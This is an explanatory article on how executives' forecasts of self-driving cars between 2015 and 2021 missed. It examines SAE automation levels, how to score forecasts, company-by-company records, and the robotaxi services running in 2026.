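# Failed forecasts of self-driving cars and what they imply for AI timelines

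## What would count as self-driving cars having arrived?

A self-driving car, in the loosest sense, is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the work of a human driver. Between about 2012 and 2020, executives at Tesla, General Motors, Ford, Google, Lyft and other companies predicted when such cars would arrive. Most of the dates they gave were between 2017 and 2021, and nearly all passed without the cars arriving. People who argue about AI timelines, meaning forecasts of when AI systems will reach some level of ability, often cite this record as a warning. The strength of that warning depends first on what the executives said would exist by those dates, which the phrase "self-driving car" doesn't specify.

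SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) is the standard reference for the field's vocabulary. SAE, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, found that people use "self-driving" for cars with no driver present, cars whose occupants are not driving, and cars in which software does any part of the driving. By the last definition, a car that keeps its lane and its distance from the car ahead on the motorway is already self-driving. SAE advises against using the term. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, also advises against it because people too often misapply it to cars that still need an attentive driver.

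### The SAE levels

SAE replaces the single term "self-driving" with six levels, numbered 0 to 5, according to how software and human divide the work of driving. That work includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and responding to what happens on it, and planning and signalling manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. SAE separately defines the "fallback" as dealing with a breakdown or with conditions outside the system's design. At Level 0 the human does everything, and at Level 1 the human gets sustained help with either steering or speed. The forecasts were never about these two levels.

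In a Level 2 system, or supervised driving system, the software steers and controls speed together, while the human watches the road and must be ready to step in at any moment. The plain-language guide *Driving Automation Definitions* puts it as "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving". Examples include the version of Tesla's Full Self-Driving sold to customers and Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro, which changes lanes, turns at junctions and responds to traffic lights from the start of a trip to its end. A system can be very capable and still be Level 2, because the human remains responsible.

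At Level 3 the software does all the driving in certain conditions. The human may look away but must take over on request, normally with at least several seconds' notice. Mercedes sold such a system, Drive Pilot, which German regulators approved in late 2021. According to *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, it worked only on congested stretches of motorway with detailed maps, in daylight and good weather, at no more than 64 km/h. Mercedes left it out of the new S-Class launched in January 2026. Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that BMW does not offer Level 3 on its facelifted 7 Series either, and that the company blames weak demand. Other makers are still working on Level 3, and TechNode's *BYD secures permit for Level 3 driving tests at 120 km/h* (2026) describes a Chinese carmaker testing it at motorway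 speed.

Level 4 software also handles the fallback, which means bringing the car to a stable stop if something goes wrong, for example on the hard shoulder with the hazard lights on. Nobody on board has to be ready to take over, so a passenger can sleep. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs Level 4 robotaxis, which are driverless cars that the public can hail. Autocar's *When will self-driving cars be a reality?* described the Level 4 passenger as a permanent back-seat driver, "but in limited areas only".

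Level 5 removes the limits, so the software can drive anywhere in its region of the world that a typically skilled human could, but no such product exists. Under SAE's definition, a Level 5 car may wait out a white-out snowstorm that would also stop a human, and a car that can drive everywhere in the United States but cannot cross into Canada for legal reasons still qualifies.

According to SAE, a higher level of automation is not necessarily better than a lower one and need not come later. Driverless shuttles on enclosed airport courses have operated at Level 4 for decades, and a Level 3 system for open roads in bad weather is harder to engineer. The industry has not moved through the levels in order either. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, from the German trade publication Autohaus, reports that Mercedes and BMW are leaving Level 3 for now while robotaxis advance.

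The levels also make a poor test of whether a forecast came true, because nobody measures them. SAE accepts that no set of tests could conclusively verify a system's level. The manufacturer assigns the level based on what it designed the system to do, so a Level 5 system doesn't drop to Level 4 when it meets a road it can't handle. San Francisco's transport agency (SFMTA) therefore wrote in *Levels of Automation* (2023) that the robotaxis on the city's streets "strive for" Level 4. A company that had promised "Level 4 by 2021" could in principle have kept its promise by declaring a prototype Level 4.

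In older statements, "Level 4" may mean something closer to today's Level 5, because NHTSA once had its own scale. The U.S. Department of Transportation set it out as five levels, numbered from zero, and the top one, Level 4, meant a car that handles an entire trip without needing the driver to be available. SAE has also revised its definitions. SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021) lists a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4 among that year's main changes.

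### Where the car can drive, and who is helping

A level means little without an operating domain, which is the places, roads, speeds and weather in which a system is designed to drive itself. SAE's examples include a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph, and a truck that carries parts along one route from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Both could be Level 4, but neither would be much use to a commuter. Shrinking the domain is the easiest way to make a driverless car possible, so a forecast without a domain leaves out most of the difficulty.

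Companies usually test with a safety driver, an employee who sits in the car, watches the software and takes over when necessary. Under SAE's rules, a prototype designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 with a safety driver on board. That rule is too generous for judging whether self-driving cars have arrived. While an employee is there to catch mistakes, outsiders cannot tell whether the software could have managed alone, and the company is still paying someone to sit in the car. Below, "driverless" means operating on public roads with no human in the vehicle who is responsible for driving, though passengers may be on board.

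A driverless car may still have remote human help. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot resolve, but the software keeps driving. SAE gives the example of a car that stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed. In remote driving, a person elsewhere steers and brakes in real time, which SAE does not count as automation. An intermediate case is a car with nobody inside whose software depends on a remote human to take over on request, which SAE places at Level 3. An empty driver's seat therefore doesn't show how much the software can do without also knowing what role any remote person plays and how often they act.

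Self-driving cars sometimes need help in person. Within months of the approval of robotaxi services in San Francisco in June 2022, the county's transportation authority complained that cars run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, were stopping unexpectedly in traffic lanes and obstructing fire crews. Such stops can be a nuisance or a danger to other people even when they are safe for the passenger. The Conversation reported that Cruise technicians had to go out and move the cars in several cases.

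### Five events that people have called arrival

The least demanding standard is a demonstration drive, in which a car completes a trip once, usually on a route its makers chose. Torque News' *NHTSA steps help us understand self driving cars* described a video of a Google car taking a blind man from his home to a drive-through restaurant and back, with a sighted co-driver in the passenger seat, and took it as a sign that Google's cars had already reached the top of NHTSA's old scale. A demonstration proves that the trip is possible but gives very little idea of how often it would succeed. If a car can finish a given route without help half the time, a team that tries ten times has a 99.9% chance of at least one clean run to film. A service making a thousand such trips a day with the same car would fail on about five hundred of them.

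The next milestone is a driverless ride for the public in one city. Riders pick the destinations and times, so the company can no longer choose which runs to show. But it still chooses the operating domain, and it can pick a city with wide streets and little rain.

To serve many cities, a company must repeat its success in places with different road layouts, weather and driving habits. Cost also begins to matter at this stage, because a company can subsidise one city for years as a research project but would struggle to subsidise fifty. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that robotaxi fleets are growing on three continents.

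Many people who heard the forecasts pictured a car they could buy that would drive itself anywhere. Such a car is much harder to build than a robotaxi, because its owner will take it down unmapped farm tracks and out in sleet, and there may be no depot nearby to send a technician. SAE points out that for someone who cannot drive, only a Level 5 car would do everything that an ordinary car does for someone who can. NHTSA says that no vehicle now on sale in the United States is fully automated or "self-driving".

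The last event is driverless cars making up a large share of traffic, which depends on factories, prices and laws as much as on software. If a country replaces one in fifteen of its cars each year, and every new car from tomorrow were driverless, two thirds of the cars on its roads would still need a driver after five years. Robotaxis could raise the driverless share of traffic faster, since a taxi covers far more miles a day than a private car, but this event still has to come years after the others.

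Now take an invented forecast, "self-driving cars by 2020", and grant it the whole of that year.

| What "self-driving cars" means | Verdict at the end of 2020 |
|---|---|
| A demonstration drive | True years earlier, if a co-driver may be on board |
| A driverless ride for the public in one city | True from October, when Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area |
| Driverless service in many cities | False |
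| A car on sale that drives itself anywhere | False |
| Driverless cars as a large share of traffic | False |

The standard in the fourth row was far from met, as The Conversation found no car of even Level 3 for sale in the United States at the end of 2022. The verdict in the second row changes to false if "by" means before 2020 began. Under the loosest definition, in which software does part of the driving, someone could have called the forecast true on the day it was made. A vague forecast lets its author and its critics each pick the reading that suits them afterwards.

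### Tests and probabilities

The remedy is a resolution criterion, a stated test for judging whether a forecast came true. One for the invented sentence might read: on 31 December 2020, in at least one American city of more than 100,000 people, any adult can hail a car through a public app, without an invitation, and ride with nobody in the vehicle responsible for driving and no remote driver. Each clause prevents a dispute. "Without an invitation" excludes a trial for selected customers, and "no remote driver" excludes a car that somebody is steering from an office. The criterion deliberately avoids the SAE levels and relies on things an outsider could check, though confirming that there is no remote driver would take some effort. It leaves out price, waiting times and how much of the city the service covers, so a forecaster who cares about those has to add them.

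A good criterion settles whether a forecast came true. Judging whether the forecaster's confidence was reasonable also requires looking at calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about thirty should fail to happen, so a single miss shows little.

Statements like the invented one are hard to score because they include no probability. A flat "will" sounds like 90% or more. If ten companies each meant 90% and their chances of success were independent, the probability of all ten missing would be one in ten billion. So if all ten missed, either the companies were far too confident or their chances were not independent. For driverless cars they surely weren't, because the companies worked on the same problem with similar tools, and one unforeseen difficulty could delay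 them all. Ten misses from a shared mistake are still good evidence of that mistake, but they are much weaker evidence that technology forecasts in general predict arrival too early, because for that purpose they count as closer to one case than ten.

### Forecasts, targets and sales claims

Some people who gave dates were not trying to estimate a probability. A forecast is a statement of what the speaker thinks will happen, and it should be judged by its accuracy and, over many forecasts, by its calibration.

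A target is a date that a company has decided to work towards. Managers may sensibly choose one that they have only a one-in-three chance of meeting, because an early date prompts staff and suppliers to act. A missed target is therefore weak evidence of what the engineers believed. It is more useful to ask whether the company committed enough money and people to the target, and whether it openly changed the date once the evidence showed it was unrealistic. A target becomes a forecast when the company invites investors or city planners to rely on it.

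A sales claim is meant to persuade a buyer, so it should be compared with the product on the day of sale. Buyers of Tesla's "full self-driving" option, which The Conversation priced at $15,000 in 2023, acknowledged that they were getting a beta version and bore all the risk. The product already fell short of the ordinary meaning of its name when they bought it. Level numbers have also been inflated. SAE forbids fractional levels, but Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) describes Chinese carmakers advertising "L2.5" and "L2.9" without anyone verifying the claims. *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training* (King, 2026) reviews MB.Drive Assist Pro as a "Level 2++" system, which is Level 2 under SAE's definitions.

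In practice the categories overlap. A chief executive who names a year on stage while the company is taking money for the feature is setting a target and selling a product, and may also be stating a belief. It seems fair to score the year as a forecast, since the audience heard it as one. It is less certain what a missed date shows about the speaker's judgment, because someone with a car to sell might have named the same year without believing it.

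## What did Tesla, GM, Ford and others predict, and when?

By the end of 2017, Tesla, GM, Ford, BMW, Volvo, Lyft, the Chinese internet company Baidu and the chipmaker Nvidia had each named a year no later than 2021 for self-driving cars. Some speakers promised a car that its owner could send anywhere, while others promised a fleet of taxis in mapped districts, or that self-driving cars would make a certain share of all journeys. Critics often quote these dates together as if they all concerned one product.

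| Kind of promise | Speaker | Said | What would exist | Date promised | What the company had done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private car | Elon Musk, Tesla | December 2015 | "Complete autonomy" on any road | About the end of 2017 | Sold only systems that needed an attentive driver |
| Private car | Elon Musk, Tesla | January 2016 | A car in New York that comes when its owner calls from Los Angeles | About January 2018 | Offered no such function |
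| Private car | Wang Jin, Baidu | 2015 | Driverless cars on sale to Chinese consumers | 2020 | Tested robotaxis, sold no driverless cars |
| Demonstration | Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2016 | One drive from Los Angeles to New York without human input | End of 2017 | Had not made the drive |
| Robotaxis | Mark Fields, Ford | August 2016 | A high-volume taxi without steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Ran no driverless service |
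| Robotaxis | Dan Ammann, GM | November 2017 | Fleets in several dense cities | 2019 | Postponed the launch and went on testing |
| Robotaxis | Elon Musk, Tesla | April 2019 | More than a million cars | 2020 | Ran none |
| Share of rides | John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides in fully autonomous cars | 2021 | Sold its self-driving unit |
| Level 3 car | Honda | 2017 | A car on the market | 2020 | Launched it in March 2021 |

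### Tesla

Musk brought his dates forward before they began to slip. *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years* (Korosec, 2015) reported that he expected complete autonomy "in approximately two years". Fifteen months earlier he had said five or six, and at a talk in October he had still been saying three (Electrek, 2015). His expected date had moved from about 2020 to the end of 2017 in little more than a year. At the October talk, Musk also suggested judging the pace of AI by whether one's predictions move closer or further away from year to year. By that measure, work on self-driving cars was speeding up in 2015.

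He told Korosec that Tesla had "all the pieces" and now had to refine them and make them work in a huge number of environments, which would take thousands of people two years. He used "level 4" to mean the top of NHTSA's old scale, and said the car must also be less likely to crash than a human driver. He expected regulators to need another year, or five or more in some places. In the meantime, the software would run in "shadow mode", in which a human drives while the company records what the software would have done.

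These conditions make the forecast harder to score, because Musk was predicting what the car would be able to do, and only Tesla would have had the data to show whether it could. But the forecast missed by a wide margin. Five years after the promised date, The Conversation found that Tesla's "full self-driving" option was still a beta version.

In the same interview, Musk described the problem that would make his forecast wrong. Dismissing a self-driving car that the hacker George Hotz had built in a garage, he said "Demoware is easy; production software is hard," and argued that Hotz's 2,000 lines of code could not cover the world's "8 billion corner cases", or unusual situations. Musk knew these situations were the hard part, but he allowed only two years for them.

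The following month he tweeted that in about two years, an owner in Los Angeles should be able to summon a car from New York, or from anywhere else connected by land and not blocked by a border. Fortune (2016) reported the tweet amid speculation that Tesla's next car, the Model 3, would drive itself. In June he repeated the two-year timeline at a conference, according to Fortune (2016), whose reporter assumed that he was still counting from December. If he was counting from June, the date had already slipped by six months. Such a slip is harder to notice in a forecast of "about two years" than in one with a calendar date.

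In October 2016, Musk told reporters that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. This demonstration drive was a much smaller promise than a car for sale that drives itself anywhere, but Tesla still missed the date. A company about to sell such a car should have found one filmed trip easy, so by January 2018 outsiders had good reason to doubt the larger claim.

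At an event for investors in April 2019, Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. A software update was supposed to turn cars that customers already owned into robotaxis, so the plan depended on the software becoming good enough within about twenty months. Muller, in *Cruise robotaxis need more work*, called the plan ambitious that July. Musk also used it to sell cars. According to Gizmodo Australia, he warned in 2019 that it was "financially insane" to buy anything other than a Tesla that would become fully self-driving.

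The later renewals appear in a list of forecasts by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. It has eight entries for Tesla's chief executive:

| Year of forecast | 2015 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted year | 2017 | 2019 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2022 | 2023 |

Musk's predicted date moved back six years over eight years, or about nine months for every year that passed. Forecasts usually improve as the event gets closer, because less can go wrong in the remaining time, but Musk's did not, and he was still wrong when predicting only a few months ahead.

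### GM

General Motors bought Cruise, then a start-up, in early 2016 for an estimated $1 billion. On 30 November 2017, GM executives told investors that the company would launch fleets of robotaxis in several dense cities in 2019. Ammann, then GM's president, said GM would be ready "if we continue on our current rate of change", according to Insurance Journal's *GM Plans Fleets of Autonomous Robo-Taxis by 2019* (2017). He also said that the timing of removing the driver would depend on safety. According to Krisher's *GM's Cruise delays autonomous ride service beyond 2019* (2019), GM planned to carry passengers without human backup drivers by the end of 2019, but the executives did not say how many cars there would be.

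Ammann was extrapolating from recent progress, but with at most 25 months until launch, Cruise's cars still had far to go. Two days before he spoke, the test cars drove reporters cautiously through busy streets and had trouble with double-parked cars and traffic cones, which are common in dense cities.

GM's finance chief also told investors that robotaxis could become a bigger business than selling cars, with better margins, and that the cost of a ride could fall from about $2.50 a mile to less than $1 by 2025. The date counts as a forecast because GM was inviting investors to rely on it.

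In January 2018 GM unveiled the car it planned to use, the Cruise AV, which had no steering wheel or pedals. In its press release, preserved in Style Magazine's *Meet the Cruise AV* (2018), GM described the car as it would be "when it goes on the road in 2019". GM had to ask NHTSA for an exemption because American safety standards assume a human driver and require, for example, an airbag in the steering wheel (Korosec, *GM Wants to Launch a Self-Driving Car Without a Steering Wheel*, 2018).

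GM's petition was much more careful than its presentation to investors, in which it had talked about "the most complex environments". According to NHTSA's *General Motors, LLC—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption* (2019), GM asked for a two-year exemption from parts of 16 standards, for no more than 2,500 cars a year. The cars would stay inside areas that GM had already mapped, below set speeds and in suitable weather, though GM expected to add rain and snow during the two years.

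NHTSA did not ask for public comments until March 2019, the year of the promised launch, and it accepted them until 20 May. The delay held up the car without pedals, but it need not have held up the taxi service. NHTSA said in the same notice that its standards did not prohibit cars with both driving software and manual controls.

Cruise gave a different reason for missing the date. On 24 July 2019 Ammann, by then its chief executive, announced that the launch would not happen that year. He wrote that Cruise needed many more testing miles to reach "the level of performance and safety validation required" (quoted in Symonds, 2019, *Cruise pushes back robo-taxi launch date*). GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, had already declined in April to repeat the goal (White, 2019, *GM Cruise to Delay Commercial Launch of Self-Driving Cars to Beyond 2019*). Ammann set no new date, and when Krisher asked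 for one, a spokesman replied, "As soon as possible." GM handled its mistake better than Tesla did, because it openly dropped the date five months in advance and did not replace it with another guess.

Cruise eventually invited the public to ride in its driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2022, and in June it began charging for night rides in Chevrolet Bolts, which still had steering wheels. That July, NHTSA announced in *General Motors—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption* (2022) that GM had applied for another exemption, this time for a new vehicle called the Cruise Origin, but GM never launched a service with a car that lacked a steering wheel.

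By September 2022 Cruise was running up to 70 driverless cars at once in San Francisco. Insurance Journal (2022) reported three new forecasts by Kyle Vogt, Cruise's co-founder and once again its chief executive. Vogt said that Cruise would start in Phoenix and Austin within 90 days, and it opened in Austin and a Phoenix suburb in December, about on time. He said that the number of cars would double or triple by the end of the year, to at least 140, but in February 2023 it was 125. He also aimed for $1 billion in revenue by 2025, about half of what GM was then putting into Cruise each year.

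Cruise (2023) argued in a February post that people were wrong to judge how fast it could expand by the deadlines missed during the research years. It had needed seven years to get one driverless car onto the streets of San Francisco, because each step required experiments that usually failed. In the year before the post, it had grown to 125 cars and from one city to three. The argument is reasonable as far as it goes, since a company does not have to repeat its research for every car it adds. Cruise's forecasts also became more accurate once they concerned repeating something it had already done. GM had told investors in October 2021 that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year. In 2023 Barra repeated that figure for 2030 and promised personal self-driving cars by the end of the decade, as Carscoops reported.

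An accident and its aftermath stopped the expansion. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which pinned her underneath. California officials accused Cruise of leaving out key facts about the accident, and the state revoked the company's licences. Vogt resigned in November, according to Fortune (2023). On 10 December 2024 GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding robotaxi development and instead work on driver assistance and, later, autonomous personal cars.

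GM's revenue forecasts for 2025 and 2030 failed when it closed the business that was supposed to earn the money. The closure is weaker evidence that the technology failed. GM cited the time and money that expansion would take, as well as "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market", which would make little sense as a reason if nobody could build a robotaxi.

### Ford

Ford made the most precise of the well-known promises. On 16 August 2016 it announced that it intended to have a Level 4 car operating commercially in a ride-hailing or ride-sharing service in 2021. The car would have no steering wheel, accelerator or brake pedal, and Ford would make it in high volumes. Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016) includes the full press release. Durbin (2016), in *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*, noted that sales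 to consumers would come later, and Alexander (2016), in *Ford Sets a Date for Its Autonomous Vehicle Future*, put them several years after 2021. Ford did not name the cities or say how many cars "high volume" meant.

Ford and Musk both used the term "level 4", but Ford specified SAE's definition, which allows a car to be confined to a small operating domain. Musk had promised a car that could drive itself on any road. Electrek described Ford's later target as behind Tesla's, even though Ford had set itself an easier task.

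Ford committed resources to its target. It planned to have about 30 test cars on the road by the end of 2016 and to triple that number in 2017. It was doubling its Silicon Valley team of more than 130 people, and it invested $75 million in Velodyne, a maker of laser sensors. It had also decided to skip Level 3 because its chief technical officer, Raj Nair, saw the handover between software and driver as a problem.

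In 2019 Ford's chief executive, Jim Hackett, said, "We overestimated the arrival of autonomous vehicles." Bryan Salesky, head of Argo AI, the company developing Ford's driving software, then said the 2021 car would work only in a specific area of a city, have a limited top speed and not be for sale, Autocar reported. Much of this was less of a retreat than it sounded, because a Level 4 taxi always implied a limited area and Ford had never offered private buyers a car in 2021. Salesky was correcting the public's understanding of "fully autonomous" as well as Ford's promise. But Ford had also promised high volume, which was hard to reconcile with operating in only one part of a city.

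Ford had no driverless service at the end of 2021. In October 2022 Ford and Volkswagen, by then joint majority owners of Argo AI, stopped funding the company, and it closed. Both carmakers turned from Level 4 to Levels 2 and 3, so Ford was then working on the handover that Nair had wanted to avoid.

### Other companies

Established carmakers had recently been more cautious. In December 2015, Leftlane News' *Musk* put their consensus for driverless cars at 2025 to 2030. Eight months later, BMW and Volvo were also planning driverless cars by 2021, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Look ma, no hands*, and Electrek found Ford's date in line with most of the industry. It seems unlikely that so many companies had independently discovered in those months that they could solve the problem at least four years sooner. Max Warburton, an analyst at Bernstein Research, later wrote that constant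 talk of "dinosaurs" and disruption had worn down car executives. If he was right, the shared date of 2021 was based more on rivals' announcements than on engineers' measurements.

In 2013, Nissan forecast self-driving cars for 2020, and in 2017, Nvidia's chief executive forecast them for 2021. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list both predictions. Uber planned to buy up to 24,000 self-driving Volvos between 2019 and 2021, but it sold its self-driving division in 2020. At Baidu, Wang Jin promised Chinese consumers driverless cars by 2020, and the company's chief scientist predicted self-driving cars for 2019.

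Lyft's forecast was the boldest of these, because it required passengers to adopt self-driving cars as well as engineers to build them. In 2016 its co-founder John Zimmer predicted that most Lyft rides would be in fully autonomous cars within five years, and that private car ownership would "all but end" by 2025. Even if a perfect self-driving car had been ready in 2019, Lyft would have had only two years to replace most of its drivers. By 2022 Zimmer was saying that the technology would not replace drivers for at least a decade.

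Google has the strongest claim to have met its target date. Korosec reported in 2015 that it hoped to commercialise its technology by 2020, and Waymo began offering public driverless rides near Phoenix in October 2020. Whether this met the target depends on how large a business "commercialise" implied. Honda had a more modest goal, a Level 3 car by 2020, and delivered it about three months late.

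In 2016 Business Insider made the best-known forecast, which put the number of self-driving cars in use by 2020 at 10 million. Gizmodo Australia pointed out that this figure included partly autonomous cars, so whether the forecast was right depends on how much automation a car needs to count as self-driving. Business Insider also predicted that cars able to handle a whole journey without help would appear in 2019, but none that a person could buy did. Hagerty's *Self-driving cars seem further away than ever* (2020) omitted the qualification about partial autonomy. It described the 10 million as an estimate for American roads and compared it with the number of fully autonomous cars then on the market, which was zero.

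Around 2015, Britain's motor industry association, the SMMT, forecast that British factories would be making more than 100,000 Level 3 cars by 2020, and Level 4 or 5 cars by 2025. Carmakers had made their optimistic predictions at around the same time as one another, and by 2020, when AM-online revisited the SMMT's forecast, they were backing away from them together. Daimler's chief executive had spoken of a "reality check" in November 2019, and Volkswagen said it did not expect to see Level 4 or 5 cars on the road in any practical timescale.

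### Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's table

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected these and older forecasts in an essay on whether AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work by 2043, at or below the cost of human labor. They wanted to show that early demonstrations lead forecasters to expect reliable products too soon. Their table lists 31 forecasts, from a 1940 book that expected self-driving by 1960 to Musk's 2023 forecast. They graded 27 "overoptimistic" and four "unknown".

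The four unknowns are the forecasts for 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2030, the only years that had not ended when Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote. In effect, they marked every forecast whose year had passed as overoptimistic. The 27 grades all rest on a single judgment, that self-driving had not arrived by early 2023, so anyone who uses a looser definition of arrival would reject many of them.

The paper acknowledges part of this problem in two notes. It reads "widespread" or "available for sale" into some of the forecasts, and concedes that pilot taxi services might otherwise make some of them true. This could change many of the results, because 14 of the 27 forecasts name 2020 or later, and all 14 would count as correct if one company's public driverless rides in one city were enough. That standard is too lenient for most of them. BMW's chief executive, for example, was presumably talking about BMW's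 cars, not Waymo's. But it would be fair for a general forecast about the technology.

They also note that many of the forecasts were for "by" a year, not "in" it. This affects the grades only if Waymo's service counts as the arrival of self-driving cars. For example, Intel's chief technology officer, speaking in 2012, gave 2022 as the year. If Waymo's service counts, "by 2022" would be right, but "in 2022" would be too pessimistic by two years.

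Some rows are only loosely forecasts about cars. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which covers driving only by implication. Another row, for 1973, records the date given by just 25% of the AI experts in a survey. The five forecasts from before 1975 also looked 15 or 20 years ahead, whereas the median for the thirteen made between 2015 and 2017 was four years. A missed four-year product date is a different kind of error from a wrong twenty-year guess about a technology that barely existed, and AI companies' current announcements are more like the product dates.

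The more serious weakness is how the forecasts were selected. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders offered the table as a "flavor" of the difficulty and gave no rule for choosing forecasts. They left out the carmakers' consensus of 2025 to 2030 and Honda's near miss, and seven of their 27 failures are Musk's. The table is good evidence that many prominent people named dates that were too early, but it cannot show what proportion of all forecasts about self-driving cars were wrong.

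## How late were the predictions, judged by what runs in 2026?

In December 2026, a visitor to San Antonio or Tampa can use an app to hail a car with nobody in the driver's seat, but no one can yet buy a car that will drive itself on any road. Forecasts of driverless taxis were mostly off by a few years, while forecasts of a car for sale that drives itself anywhere have yet to come true.

### Waymo and other robotaxi companies

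Waymo runs the largest driverless service in the United States. On 24 February 2026 it took its first public riders in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, which brought it to ten metropolitan areas, according to Waymo's *Ready to Ride*. It then added Nashville, followed by Tampa, San Diego and Denver on 1 September. That makes fourteen, although Herger counted thirteen that day in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026). The total had reached fifteen by 20 October, according to Herger's *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (2026).

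The number of cars varies widely between these areas. Herger reproduces Bloomberg's estimates of more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only about 100 each in Nashville and Dallas, and dozens in San Antonio and Denver. The three largest fleets made up roughly 70% of the total. The Denver service covered 155 square kilometres (60 square miles), so calling it a "metropolitan area" overstates its size. The zones are growing quickly. In late October, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*), equal to about a sixth of the total area in Bloomberg's list.

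The four February launches were also by invitation, with Waymo choosing riders from the tens of thousands who had downloaded its app. At most six areas therefore had a service open to every adult in February. San Antonio didn't open to everyone until 14 October, the same day as San Diego and Tampa, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

California has the best ride counts, because Waymo must report them to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September, or about 357,000 a week. This was a record, and 50% more than in September 2025. But the weekly rate was only about 8% above the best weekly rate in April, and there were 3% fewer rides in the third quarter than in the second. Waymo had kept its cars off freeways for more than two months until the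 end of July, which probably explains much of the summer dip.

National figures are rougher. *Tesla sollen laut Musk 2027 weltweit autonom fahren können* (trend, 2026) gives more than 500,000 rides a week in early December, but the true number may be nearer 600,000. San Francisco and Los Angeles had a little under 60% of the cars in Bloomberg's list. If cars elsewhere were equally busy in September, California's 357,000 weekly rides imply about 610,000 for the country. Herger's headline suggests 4 million rides a month, or over 900,000 a week. That would require the smaller fleet outside California to have carried more than twice as many riders over the summer as the larger fleet inside it, which is hard to believe.

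In February Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said the company was "on track" for more than a million rides a week by the end of 2026. It will probably miss that target. Waymo had about 4,000 cars in mid-October and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It reportedly also wanted 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). At 500,000 rides a week, 4,000 cars average 125 rides each, so 8,000 equally busy cars would provide a million. The target therefore seems to require doubling the fleet in about ten weeks and finding riders for all the new cars. Finding riders may be harder, since Waymo's cars in California drove 47.9% of their miles with no rider aboard in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. A miss would still be a much smaller error than those of the 2010s, because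 Waymo is predicting how fast an existing service will grow.

Other companies run driverless services. Amazon's Zoox, whose vehicles have no steering wheel or pedals, opened to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go passed 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, by Baidu's own count.

### Tesla

In November 2025, Tesla aimed to remove the safety drivers in Austin by the end of the year, according to Tesla North's *Tesla 2025 Annual Shareholder Meeting* (2025). It started giving rides there without a human supervisor in the car in January 2026, and it counts the service's safety record from January 22, according to 新浪汽车's *特斯拉股东大会* (2026). If the first such ride counts as meeting the target, Tesla was about three weeks late, a short delay by its standards. At the November shareholder meeting, it also named Miami, Dallas, Phoenix and Las Vegas as its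 next cities. By December 2026 its robotaxis were running in eight cities, all in Texas and Florida, so it had not yet reached Phoenix or Las Vegas.

Tesla has a driverless service, but it is still small. Its robotaxis had covered 10 million driverless miles by December, 新浪汽车 reports. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California alone in the third quarter, so in that state they match Tesla's entire total about every four weeks.

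The Cybercab, a two-seat Tesla without a steering wheel or pedals, began carrying passengers in Austin in September. It has since started in Dallas, and Tesla planned to add Miami in December, according to 刘 (2026), in *特斯拉股东大会划重点*. American rules still require a foot-operated brake pedal. Unlike GM, which applied for an exemption, Tesla certified for itself that the Cybercab meets the rules, *trend* reports, and is now in a dispute with the regulator.

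Tesla also intends to sell "a few" Cybercabs to the public in December 2026, for $29,990 plus $299 a month for the software. They would be the first self-driving vehicles without a steering wheel sold to the public, according to Levin's *Tesla Will Sell 'A Few' Cybercabs This Month, Elon Musk Says*. The Cybercab looks like the private driverless car that Musk has been promising since 2015, but it will work only in certain zones, and the owner will have no controls to drive it outside them. Most people who waited for a self-driving car of their own would not accept that this one fulfils the promise.

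On 3 December 2026 Musk told Tesla's shareholders that he was 99% confident its unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year" (Ehsan 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). In trend's report of the same forecast, Musk said he would be "shocked" if the software did not work everywhere in 2027. Tesla had already promised in October to bring unsupervised driving to customers' cars in 2027 (Lambert 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

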